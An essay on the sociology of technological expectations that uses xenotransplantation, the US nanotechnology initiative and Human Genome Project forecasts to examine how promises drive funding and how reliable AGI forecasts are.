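# What the sociology of technological expectations says about AGI forecasts and their reliability

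## How promises about technology act on the present

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how claims about a technology's future affect what people do in the present. Its scholars ask who makes such claims, who spends money or changes plans because of them, and how people revise them once the promised date has passed. Many of their cases come from medicine, materials and electronics. Artificial intelligence (AI) is another case, because its developers make large claims about systems they have not yet built, and investors and governments already act on those claims.

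The largest of these claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. The choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. Some people would say AGI had arrived once a system matched an ordinary adult, others only once it matched the best experts in every field. Some count only work done at a computer, while others add physical tasks or require that the system be cheap enough to replace paid staff. Two people who agree entirely about future progress may therefore give dates seventeen years apart, if one means the year a system matches an ordinary adult, say 2028, and the other means the year it matches the best experts in every field, say 2045. Partly for this reason, some writers prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial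 revolution.

### Forecasts and promises

A forecast is a claim about the future that somebody can later score, so it needs an event that observers would recognise, a date and preferably a probability. "There is a 30 per cent chance that an AI system will pass this examination by the end of 2030" is a forecast, whereas "AGI is coming soon" is too vague to score. A promise is a claim about the future that recruits support, such as money, staff, political permission or patience, and its success depends on who provides it. A promissory vision is a promise that presents a whole picture of a future technology to win that support.

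The same statement can be both a forecast and a promise. Suppose the head of a company tells investors that its systems will reach AGI within three years. A forecaster can write down the date and wait to see whether the claim was right, but the investors have to decide this month whether to fund the company. If they do, the statement has worked as a promise, whether or not the forecast proves correct. A forecast can also be accurate without anyone acting on it.

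A 1995 American securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits by disappointed investors if they add warnings to their statements about the future. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) reprints one such warning from a January 2000 press release by PE Corporation, which ran the gene-sequencing business Celera Genomics. The warning lists words that mark a statement as forward-looking, such as "believe", "expect" and "potential", then gives reasons why things might turn out differently, including that nobody had tried Celera's business plan before. Brown complains that promise-makers create a sense of certainty in the main story and protect themselves further down the page.

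Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed looking at the future rather than into it. This means studying how people use claims about the future today to gather resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, rather than asking, as most people do, whether the claims will come true. Performativity is the capacity of such a claim to change what happens, whether towards the predicted outcome or away from it. A forecast of a shortage can lead people to hoard and so cause the shortage, or lead a government to build up stocks and so prevent it. In technology, the usual example is Moore's law, the prediction of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Some people read it as self-fulfilling because chip makers planned around it.

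The field took shape over little more than a decade. In *Promising technology*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, van Lente (1993) argued that social studies of technology had somewhat neglected promises, although promises play a part in every phase of innovation. He returned to the subject in *Forceful Futures* (2000), a chapter in a collection whose contributors studied other people's predictions rather than making their own. Sociologists, economists and innovation scholars formed an Expectations Network in 2002, and Brown and Michael's paper appeared a year later. By the time Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) published *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial van Lente co-wrote, the subject had a name and the journal *Technology Analysis and Strategic Management* regularly published work on it.

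### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. He traced this at three levels, through a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television, which he used to study the general Western faith in technical progress. The membrane case, which he later wrote up with Arie Rip, shows most clearly how separate organisations come to bind one another, because it concerns a whole field of research.

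A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Membranes are used to take the salt out of sea water and to clean the blood of kidney patients. Van Lente described the rise of the field as the emergence of a social world around the promise of a possible technology. The process, now known as the promise-requirement cycle, begins when somebody voices the promise, for instance that membranes will separate liquids and gases more cheaply than existing methods. At that point, nobody has to act on it.

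Other organizations then have to decide how to respond. A chemical company can set up its own membrane group, work with someone else's or do nothing, but doing nothing becomes risky once its rivals are talking about membranes. Universities and ministries face a similar choice. These organizations watch each other, and every new entrant gives the rest another reason to think the technology is promising, even if no membrane has improved.

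As more organisations join, they break the general promise down into an agenda. "Cheaper separation" becomes a list of tasks, such as making a membrane that does not clog or one that survives strong acid. The promise then becomes a requirement, because sponsors now expect researchers to do what they once said they could.

The tasks take years, so sponsors protect the work by setting money aside for it and exempting it from the profit tests they would apply to a finished product. Van Lente found that expectations at Akzo both shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Under this protection, researchers produce results, which become the basis for new promises, and the cycle starts again.

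This sequence does not require anyone to lie. A manager who privately doubts membranes may still fund them because competitors might be right. This is the most useful part of the account, because it explains how a whole industry can commit itself to a future in which few of its members firmly believe. The account is weaker in its choice of cases. Membrane technology did become a field, so studying it cannot show how many other promises failed as soon as someone made them.

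Brown adds that promises tend to be too large because they compete for the same investors and headlines. A modest promise may not attract enough allies to get started, so exaggeration is almost a requirement. He also cites van Lente's explanation of why enthusiasm often ends suddenly. As problems mount, supporters grow nervous, so advocates have to promote the technology harder. The gap between claims and results widens until the claims become too difficult to sustain. Confidence then collapses, and people look for someone to blame.

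### The certainty trough

How much people believe a promise about a technology seems to depend partly on how close they are to the work. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who had earlier written a history of nuclear missile guidance, called it an oversimplification to expect those who know a technology best to trust it most. The pattern he proposed is easiest to picture as a graph, with distance from the making of the knowledge on the horizontal axis and uncertainty on the vertical axis.

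Uncertainty is high among the people closest to the technology, who design and test it, because they remember the odd results and judgement calls behind the published figures. It is lower among users and backers, who receive the figures without that history. It rises again among the people furthest away, who oppose the technology or are committed to a rival one. The dip in the middle is the certainty trough. MacKenzie presented it as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, so it has no units and can't provide numerical estimates.

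Lahsen disputes MacKenzie's pattern at the near end of the graph, where it would lead one to expect the most doubt. She observed and interviewed climate modellers, and found that makers and users were hard to tell apart because people at many sites contribute to a large climate model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. People who work closely on a model know its difficulties, but they can also become attached to it.

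A more obvious difficulty is that many scientists speak in public with great confidence about their own inventions. Brown and Michael dealt with this by separating the person from the role. A scientist in the laboratory is a maker of knowledge and has a maker's doubts. When raising money, the same scientist becomes a user of that knowledge and moves into the trough. Brown and Michael thought that switching between these roles need not be contradictory, or feel contradictory to the scientist.

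The addition is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can always reclassify a confident maker as a fundraiser. A fair test would compare what the same people say as makers and as fundraisers. Brown partly does this by comparing journal articles with press releases. Scientists usually mention other possible explanations of their results in papers, but in press releases from the same research communities, much of that caution gives way to words like "breakthrough" and "first". Brown concludes that scientists can no longer simply blame journalists for hype. This matters in practice for AI because many of the people who know most about the leading systems also work for the companies that sell them.

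### Pig organs and the memory of past hopes

Brown and Michael drew their evidence from xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissue and organs into people. They used documents going back two decades or more, in-depth interviews with people closely involved in the field (company and public-laboratory researchers, surgeons and policy officials), and focus groups with members of the public. The interviewers asked people what they had once expected, how that had changed, and whether newer fields such as stem cells would go the same way.

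Transplanting animal organs into people was an old idea that had fallen into almost complete disrepute before genetic engineering revived it. Researchers could now give pig tissue some of the genetic markers of the human immune system, which they hoped would prevent hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on an organ from another species. In the early 1990s, one of the main British companies in the field predicted that it would be running clinical trials in 1996. The forecast was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. It was also a promise, part of a campaign that sustained funding and goodwill for years.

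Brown and Michael's interviewees looked back on that period with some embarrassment. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everybody would get a pig heart at fifty, and thought that a drug company had paid for much of the work because it saw a market for drugs that suppress the immune system. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for raising expectations too far, but admitted to judging with hindsight. A company researcher explained that people had assumed a pig organ would behave much like a human one once they overcame hyperacute rejection, but then other immune barriers appeared.

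A remark by a British regulator shows how an expectation about which use of a technology would come first determined who sat on the regulatory body. The body had a transplant surgeon among its members because transplants of whole animal organs had seemed imminent. It had no neurologist, although some researchers hoped to put animal cells into the brain.

Those who had made the promises did not bear most of the harm. Brown reports that in Britain, experiments on primates in this field were among the most severe the law allowed, and were justified by very optimistic estimates of the benefit to patients. Novartis, the pharmaceutical company behind the British firm Imutran, withdrew its funding almost overnight, just as reports leaked out that negative findings had been concealed. People with Parkinson's disease in one of the discussion groups described hearing of one breakthrough after another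 and then nothing more. One wanted researchers to hold back general announcements until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

Pig organs have since returned. In September 2026 the American company eGenesis said that five people had received its gene-edited pig kidneys since March 2024 and that one had passed nine months without dialysis. US regulators had still not approved such organs for general use in October 2026, when United Therapeutics opened a plant in Houston to produce them commercially "if and when" approval comes (Adkison, 2026, *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs*).

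When the interviews took place, around 2002, almost everyone agreed that early optimism about animal organs had given way to disappointment. They disagreed about whether the same would happen with stem cells. The kidney surgeon thought it would not, arguing that putting a pig kidney into a human went against basic biology and that stem cells would not face such serious obstacles. The chair of a national kidney patients' organisation said that patients saw stem cells as having overtaken animal organs. A biotechnology researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute, which had started much of the interest in cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles as animal organs and said that people seeking funding were under pressure to hype their work.

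Brown and Michael read this split as an example of the certainty trough. In their account, those closest to primary research applied the lesson of one technology to the next, while those further away could give up on the old field and still believe in the new one. The surgeon fits this reading if we measure distance separately for each technology, since he or she had worked on the immunology of animal transplants and would mainly have been a user of stem cells. The evidence is thin. Brown and Michael call it a small snapshot, and people who have lost faith in something may remember having believed in it more firmly than they did.

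### Why high hopes do not date a technology

The Roslin researcher's view contains a simple model of innovation in which a new technology attracts high hopes, then meets obstacles, then disappoints. If this pattern always held, anyone could use it to forecast, because high hopes would show that a technology was young and that obstacles and disappointment would follow.

Brown and Michael object that the argument is circular. We call a technology young because people have high hopes for it, then explain those hopes by its youth, without examining the technology itself. Their own case shows the problem, because the excitement of the early 1990s was about an old and discredited idea. Brown makes a similar point about stem cells, which he describes as a second attempt after earlier ambitions in regenerative medicine had failed.

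Their remedy was to ask two separate questions about a field: whether the activities are new, and whether the people and institutions involved are new to working with each other. The answers can differ, since an established hospital network can adopt a new procedure without much upheaval, and a familiar technique can require unfamiliar partners to work together. They expected the most radical talk where both the work and the relationships are new, because people there have the most persuading to do. This helps only if one establishes the newness from evidence other than the talk, such as contracts, staff lists or trial records. Later in the same paper, however, they treat radical talk as a sign that new networks are emerging, which makes the reasoning partly circular again.

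The best-known version of the rise-and-fall story is the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In this curve, expectations climb to a peak, fall as people become disillusioned, and then recover to a steady level as people learn what the technology is good for. Many managers and policymakers use it to judge when to invest. Academics have been warier of it. The phrase "hype-disappointment cycles as a general phenomenon" appeared with a question mark after it at a 2003 workshop of the Expectations Network.

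Ten years later, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared three hypes and found that their patterns varied a lot: telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, so a setback for one project need not bring down hopes for the whole field. Three cases are too few to show how often the standard curve occurs, but they do show that no single curve fits every technology, and that an investor who assumes one may be badly wrong about what comes next.

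The curve also has no fixed timescale, so a believer can always say that the recovery has yet to come. And people remember the technologies that recovered and forget those that never did, which makes recovery look more common than it is. The curve is better treated as a popular belief that itself influences what people do. A struggling company can use it to persuade investors to wait for the upswing, while a sceptic can cite it to warn them that the peak has passed.

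### The question of truth

The sociology of expectations can explain why a person makes a claim, why it takes the form it does and what other people do because of it, but this alone does not show that the claim is false. The head of an AI company who needs capital has a motive to say that AGI is near, whether or not it is. A listener who knows this should give the statement less weight as evidence, but cannot infer from the motive that AGI is far off or estimate when it will arrive.

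The same caution applies to doubters. Brown and Michael point out that the Roslin researcher's warning was also performative, since it helped restrain stem cell promoters. Opponents of a technology and owners of its rivals can gain from pessimism, much as founders gain from optimism.

Brown goes further, arguing that expectations help to build the thing expected, so nobody can fully separate present hype from future reality or judge from outside. That is fair at the moment a claim is made, but much of the hype can be separated from reality later. The date for the British company's trials, for example, has passed, so that claim can now be checked.

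The passing of the date could not settle whether pig organs would ever work. The Roslin researcher thought the first phase of the field was nearing its end and did not know whether there would be a second. Commercial pressure, an overconfident scientist and the need to win allies explain the promises of the 1990s equally well whether a pig kidney later keeps somebody off dialysis for nine months or never works at all. Anyone trying to predict in 2002 which would happen would have needed evidence about immune rejection.

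## Nanotechnology: the trillion-dollar forecast and the rival visions

The goal of pig organ research was always an organ that would keep a patient alive. Nanotechnology is harder to judge because its goal changed while governments were funding it.

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small molecule. The US government defines nanotechnology as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across that have new properties because of their size. In the 1980s and 1990s, the word often referred instead to machines that could build almost any object molecule by molecule. Advocates of the two kinds of nanotechnology shared a name and a founding story but wanted different research.

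### Feynman's talk and Drexler's assemblers

Nanotechnology's founding story begins on 29 December 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk in Pasadena called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He argued that the laws of physics allowed building on a very small scale, and offered $1,000 to the first person to shrink the page of a book 25,000 times so that an electron microscope could still read it. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of the campaign for federal money, McCray (2005) points out that Feynman never did any such research himself. Other scientists cited the published talk only seven times in its first two decades. It became a founding text later, when advocates wanted the authority of a Nobel laureate.

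The tools arrived in the 1980s, when Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, two IBM researchers in Zurich, designed the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very sharp probe over a surface and turns the signal into a picture of individual atoms. In 1990 two researchers reported using such a probe to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a metal crystal cooled almost to absolute zero.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a much larger ambition. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the assembler, a hypothetical machine the size of a protein or smaller. An assembler would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a growing structure, where it would bond, and then do the same with the next molecule. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, but an assembler would control where each reaction happened,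 so a computer could direct it to make virtually any material or object.

One of those objects could be another assembler. If every assembler made one copy of itself in each round, one machine would become two, then four, and after thirty rounds about a billion. This is why Drexler expected such enormous consequences, good and bad. He discussed in the book how self-copying machines could make manufacturing very cheap, but could also do terrible damage if they copied themselves without limit.

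In June 1992 Senator Al Gore, just back from the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler testified that molecule-by-molecule control could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient, and raise living standards worldwide while using fewer resources. Gore was enthusiastic and knew about Feynman's talk. The promise suited its audience very well, but it is hard to score as a forecast because the passages McCray quotes contain no date or quantity.

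### Roco's campaign

Many laboratory scientists found all this embarrassing. The chemist David Jones called nanotechnology an exhibit in the "freak-show" of boundless technical optimism. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, turned it into a large government programme. He had joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic university research, in 1990. His first programme, worth about $3 million in 1991, paid for work on making very small particles. In *The US National Nanotechnology Initiative after 3 years (2001–2003)*, Roco (2004) recalls telling *Business Week* that year that the field might need five to ten years to win recognition. It took about nine, and Roco spent much of that time working to bring that recognition about.

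In November 1996 he gathered a small group of experts to prepare a research plan. A workshop the next year compared American work with foreign programmes, and on 11 March 1999 he asked the White House for half a billion dollars for one year of research. More than two dozen other topics were competing for priority. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005) is an insider account of how the plan was sold. Neal Lane was President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil was Clinton's deputy assistant for technology and economic policy. They told agencies that they would fight for any extra nanotechnology money the agencies requested, and worked with researchers on "grand challenges" that the public could easily grasp.

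Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across. He said some of these goals would take 20 years or more.

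Roco's colleagues had set out to write sober reports, but some of Drexler's imagery came back as the campaign went on. In 1998 Lane told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. Advocates' warnings that Japan and Europe were ahead also helped, as did lobbying by semiconductor companies and Senator Trent Lott's interest in new research facilities in states such as Mississippi. *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Gallo, 2009) shows that the NSF had justified basic research since 1950 by promising that social benefits would follow. The initiative's website at first carried the banner "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution", which its managers later softened to "Leading to a Revolution in Technology and Industry".

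Federal spending rose about sevenfold in seven years, by Roco's figures:

| Fiscal year | Federal nanotechnology spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 116 |
| 1998 | 190 |
| 1999 | 255 |
| 2000 | 270 |
| 2001 | 465 |
| 2002 | 697 |
| 2003 | 774 (estimate) |
| 2004 | 849 (request) |

Lane and Kalil give $422 million for 2001, the initiative's first year, but annual funding clearly grew, reaching about $1.8 billion by 2010.

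The spread of these programmes looks a lot like van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, since each country's budget gave the others another reason to spend. Japan's trade ministry pledged $225 million in 1991, and American advocates used foreign programmes as a reason to act. After Clinton's speech, about 40 other countries announced priority programmes. Government spending worldwide rose from $432 million in 1997 to about $3 billion in 2003.

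### The quarrel over assemblers

In April 2000, while Congress was still considering the first budget, Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He took Drexler's machines seriously and warned that they might copy themselves uncontrollably and destroy whole ecosystems, a possibility known as "grey goo". He wanted researchers to stop developing such machines.

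McCray found no direct evidence that Joy influenced the debate in Congress, and Lane and Kalil remember very little opposition. But the assembler, which had helped make nanotechnology exciting, had become awkward for people seeking funding because it could now make the field frightening.

One of those people was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his work in nanotechnology, and in 1999 he had urged Congress to fund the initiative. But by 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible, and he feared that talk of their dangers would reduce public support for the field. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters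 in which the two men debated assemblers.

Smalley originally objected that a machine would need fingers to hold many atoms at once in order to control a reaction. He argued that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes also work without such fingers, as do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells.

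In response to this comparison, Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes need water and cannot make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. He asked Drexler what chemistry could be as precise as an enzyme's but work without water. Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley thought this ignored how reactions happen. Pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, he argued, but seldom the desired one, and he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

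Smalley was right that nobody had built the machinery or shown that enough reactions would work. Drexler offered calculations and a strategy of using simple molecular machines to build better ones. But Smalley also claimed that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy amounted to admitting that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Both men concluded more from the lack of evidence than it justified.

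The letters appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised $3.7 billion over four years. The House had passed its version by 405 to 19. Drexler had asked for an independent review of molecular manufacturing, his later name for building with assemblers or factories of this kind. The Act instead ordered a review of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as water molecules do when water freezes.

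The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) easily answered that question, because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. Its committee also chose to consider molecular manufacturing. Self-assembly alone would not be enough for very complex products, because it cannot correct errors. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of going into the wrong place, a product with a million parts would come out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, but one with ten million parts would do so less than once in 20,000 attempts.

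Drexler's machinery might avoid this problem, but the committee could not tell whether it would work. His arguments used accepted science, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

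Drexler's supporters took this as encouragement. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Some years later, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments. The absence of assemblers is therefore weaker evidence against their feasibility than it would be after a long, well-funded attempt to build one.

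### Who took nanotechnology from whom?

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that Feynman's vision of machines building atom by atom had launched the global race for nanotechnology. In his account, specialists in other fields then stretched his term to cover any technology with nanoscale features, which let them attach the glamour of Feynman's vision to unrelated work. He wrote that once they had formed a funding coalition, its leaders tried to narrow the definition again to exclude the vision that had made the word famous. Drexler thought those leaders misunderstood the idea and feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding.

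The physicist Richard Jones calls the popular version of this story, in which chemists and materials scientists hijacked the money, "misleading at almost every point". He argues this in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He reads Feynman's talk as a loose collection of ideas about small things, several of which had already succeeded without assemblers. Writing on a tiny scale became the basis of modern computing, and depositing materials in layers of controlled thickness led to white light-emitting diodes and the lasers in DVD players.

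Jones also thinks the story gives Drexler too little credit, since the proposal to learn from the molecular machines in cells was largely Drexler's. But Jones believes Drexler drew the wrong lesson from them, because water and constant random motion make biological machines work quite differently from scaled-down gears and factories. Jones also estimates that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, so a quarrel in Washington could not explain the direction of the whole field.

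The funding record mostly supports Jones. Roco was paying for particle research in 1991, before Drexler testified to Gore, and the plan that Congress funded listed new materials, electronics, medical diagnosis and similar work. There had never been an assembler budget to divert. Drexler has the better case on publicity, because his radical vision helped to sell the programme. Lane borrowed his imagery, Smalley entered the field because of his book, and Keiper thinks that members of Congress had Drexler's version in mind when they voted.

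Scientists who excluded the assembler as unrealistic still made other extravagant promises. Roco dismissed tiny intelligent robots as science fiction, but in the same article he wrote that it was "conceivable" that nanotechnology might end suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In 2000 the initiative's aim had been earlier detection of cancer within 20 to 30 years. After three years of funding, the promise was larger and its date was closer. Roco did hedge it, but cancer killed millions of people in 2015 and still does.

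### The trillion dollars

The best-known forecast about nanotechnology was that it would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015 and require two million workers. Roco explains that the estimates date from 1999 and rested on an international study and on direct contacts with experts at large companies in the United States, Japan and Europe that already had related research programmes. The NSF published the trillion-dollar figure in a 2001 report, and by 2003, according to Roco, forecasting groups had accepted it and businesses and governments were using it to guide investment. Companies were therefore basing investment decisions on a figure that came partly from companies' own expectations.

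Repetition also separated the number from its origin, so most readers never saw how uncertain it was. Users in MacKenzie's certainty trough likewise receive a result without its history. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* reports that the figure appeared in articles, business plans and funding applications, usually without an explanation. It quotes the consultancy Cientifica on how widely people cited the NSF's numbers, but Cientifica gave the expected workforce as 200 million, a hundred times Roco's figure.

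The trillion-dollar figure included the full price of products in which nanotechnology played a key role. Nanowerk cites Cientifica's example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. Forecasters who used this method counted the whole $100, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. They also counted the full price of a car if one of its components contained nanoparticles.

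Lux Research, a market research firm, produced an even larger forecast in 2004. The National Research Council committee summarised its figures but could not verify where they came from. Lux put that year's worldwide sales at $158 billion. Established processes accounted for $146 billion of this, or 92 per cent. They included making metal alloys by decades-old methods and making microchips whose features had shrunk below 100 nanometres. This left between $12 billion and $13 billion for the emerging nanotechnologies that the initiative was supposed to promote. But $12 billion of that was the price of finished goods, so the new materials and components accounted for less than $1 billion, well under 1 per cent of the total.

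Lux predicted sales of $2.6 trillion in 2014. To reach that from $158 billion, sales would have to grow by about 32 per cent a year for ten years. If the prediction covered only emerging nanotechnologies, as Lux's other predictions for 2014 suggest, sales started at about $13 billion and would have to grow by about 70 per cent a year.

In August 2010, Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) reported an estimate of $26 billion for 2015, made up of more than $19 billion for nanomaterials, $6.8 billion for tools and $0.2 billion for devices. That is a hundredth of Lux's forecast for 2014. The forecasters may well have disagreed about growth, but their numbers could both be right if nanoscale ingredients made up 1 per cent of the price of an average product, because $26 billion of ingredients would then go into $2.6 trillion of products.

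This also shows how hard it would have been for the trillion-dollar forecast to fail. Nearly every phone and computer sold in 2015 contained chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres. A forecaster who counted these devices at full price could reach hundreds of billions of dollars without counting any new materials. Roco was already counting chips in 2004, when he cited $20 billion of nanotechnology revenue at Intel as a sign of progress.

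### Four generations of products

Roco also gave the National Research Council a timetable of four generations of products. It is more useful than the market forecasts because it describes what people would make. In the table, I give only a judgement for each generation because percentages would be falsely precise.

| Generation and date | What Roco expected | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive structures, 2001 | Coatings, and metals, plastics and ceramics with nanoscale structure | Met; they mostly improve existing products |
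| Active structures, about 2005 | Transistors, targeted drugs and moving parts | Largely met, though some important medicines came much later |
| Nanosystems, about 2010 | Three-dimensional systems made by various assembly methods | Partly met, depending on what counts as a system |
| Molecular nanosystems, about 2015 | Systems in which each molecule has a specific structure and role, leading to molecular machines | Not met as an industry; working molecular machines exist in laboratories |

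The chips are a success. In 2006 the newest factories made circuits with wires as narrow as 90 nanometres, and the most advanced transistors of 2026 contain layers of silicon only a few nanometres thick. Guided by the industry's own roadmaps, manufacturers made these advances mainly by improving how they print patterns with light, and they did not build the chips molecule by molecule.

Lipid nanoparticles, another success, are fatty particles, typically around 100 nanometres across, that carry fragile genetic material into cells. Regulators approved the first medicine of this kind in 2018, and two years later the particles carried the messenger RNA in the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19. Manufacturers mix fats dissolved in alcohol with RNA in water, and the particles assemble themselves. This process is much closer to the wet chemistry that Smalley and Jones had in mind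 than to Drexler's factories. The research behind the particles began well before the initiative, so only part of the credit belongs to the initiative.

The same particles show a weakness in Roco's timetable. His early categories were clear enough to score, but the later ones were so broad that a generous judge could find something to put in them. The particles are targeted drug carriers, which puts them in the second generation. But a typical particle contains four kinds of fat, each with a different function, plus a designed strand of RNA, so an enthusiast could argue that it belongs in the fourth generation.

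Clinton's examples from 2000 are easier to check. The text of the books in the Library of Congress is commonly estimated at about ten terabytes, and a stack of modern memory cards the size of a large sugar cube can hold that much. Individual carbon nanotubes are far stronger than steel, but nobody sells a building material with ten times steel's strength at a fraction of its weight. Doctors cannot routinely find tumours a few cells across. One of the three goals has therefore been met after 26 years, a respectable result for goals that Clinton said were two decades or more away.

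Nanotechnology research produced useful things, but the revolution that had made the word exciting never arrived. That failure did not count against the forecast because the official goal no longer included the revolution. Most of the evidence of progress could then come from established industries. AGI forecasts could be shielded from failure in the same way, because the definition of AGI also shifts. A promise of this kind becomes a usable forecast only if its makers write down what would count as the promised technology before they receive the money.

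## Genomics: promised cures and the sequencing that outran them

The Human Genome Project had a goal that anyone could check, whereas nanotechnology's supporters could redefine theirs as they went along. The goal was to read the human genome, the complete set of a person's DNA, which is about three billion chemical letters long. American planners proposed in 1988 to do this within 15 years for $3 billion. Work began in 1990, and an international team released an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, more than two years early. Other researchers filled the last gaps in 2022.

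Governments funded the Human Genome Project largely because they expected it to lead to better medicine. Many of the best-known forecasts of these benefits came from Francis Collins, the physician and geneticist who led the American side of the project from 1993. Collins often gave dates for his forecasts, and in 2010 he checked some of them, which few promoters of a technology do.

### The patient of 2010

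*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), a lecture to doctors in Boston, described an imaginary medical appointment in 2010. The patient, John, is 23, smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol. He takes 15 genetic tests for preventable illnesses, and a week later he learns that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of coronary artery disease, four times that of colon cancer and six times that of lung cancer. Drugs chosen to suit his genes bring his heart risk down to normal. Frightened by the lung cancer result, he joins a support group and gives up smoking.

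Joyner and Paneth (2019), two medical researchers, reviewed the lecture twenty years later and found the example of John unconvincing. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer 20 to 100 times, so they questioned why he would need a gene test to worry about the disease. Nobody since 1999 had found a gene that raises the risk sixfold. They also cited a pooled analysis of 18 studies, which found no good evidence that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks.

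Collins had included warnings, though people remembered them less well than the scenario about John. He called the genetics of common diseases "a formidable task" and said in a diagram caption that new treatments would generally need many more years of research. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, published a reply that called the scenario optimistic and pointed out how little anyone was investing in the studies it depended on.

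The promises grew in June 2000, when President Clinton announced the first draft of the genome at the White House. He predicted a revolution in the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", but gave no date. That year, Collins said that "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years" people would see "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". Randy Scott of Incyte Genomics predicted that scientists would understand the molecular basis of most diseases within ten years.

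Three years later, Collins (2003) gave a House subcommittee a more detailed list of forecasts in *The Future of Genomics*. By 2020, he thought "gene-based designer drugs" were likely for diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and high blood pressure. He also expected doctors to match cancer treatment to the molecular make-up of each tumour, to use genetic information routinely when prescribing, and to have transformed the care of mental illness. His testimony was also a case for more money: he credited the recent doubling of the budget of his agency's parent body with speeding up the project, and thanked Congress for its support.

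In 2021, the trade magazine GEN reviewed other forecasts Collins had made around the time of the draft sequence, which ran as far as 2040. The table adds two of these to the claims above. The verdicts are as of late 2026, and some involve judgement.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the human sequence | 1998 | 2003 | Met, apart from gaps filled in 2022 |
| Gene tests give a healthy young man useful odds for common diseases | 1999 | 2010 | Not met |
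| Drugs chosen from his genes bring his heart risk to normal | 1999 | 2010 | Not met |
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | about 2000 | 2010 | Some success in small trials; US approvals only from 2017 |
| A genome costs less than $1,000 | about 2000 | 2030 | Met at least ten years early |
| Complete transformation in treatment | 2000 | 2015–2020 | Not met |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2003 | 2013 | Tests on sale, but most predict weakly |
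| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, Alzheimer's and high blood pressure | 2003 | 2020 | Not met for these three; some cholesterol drugs fit the description |
| Cancer treatment matched to each tumour | 2003 | 2020 | Partly met |
| Genetic information used routinely in prescribing | 2003 | 2020 | Met in a few hospitals |
| Care of mental illness transformed | 2003 | 2020 | Not met |

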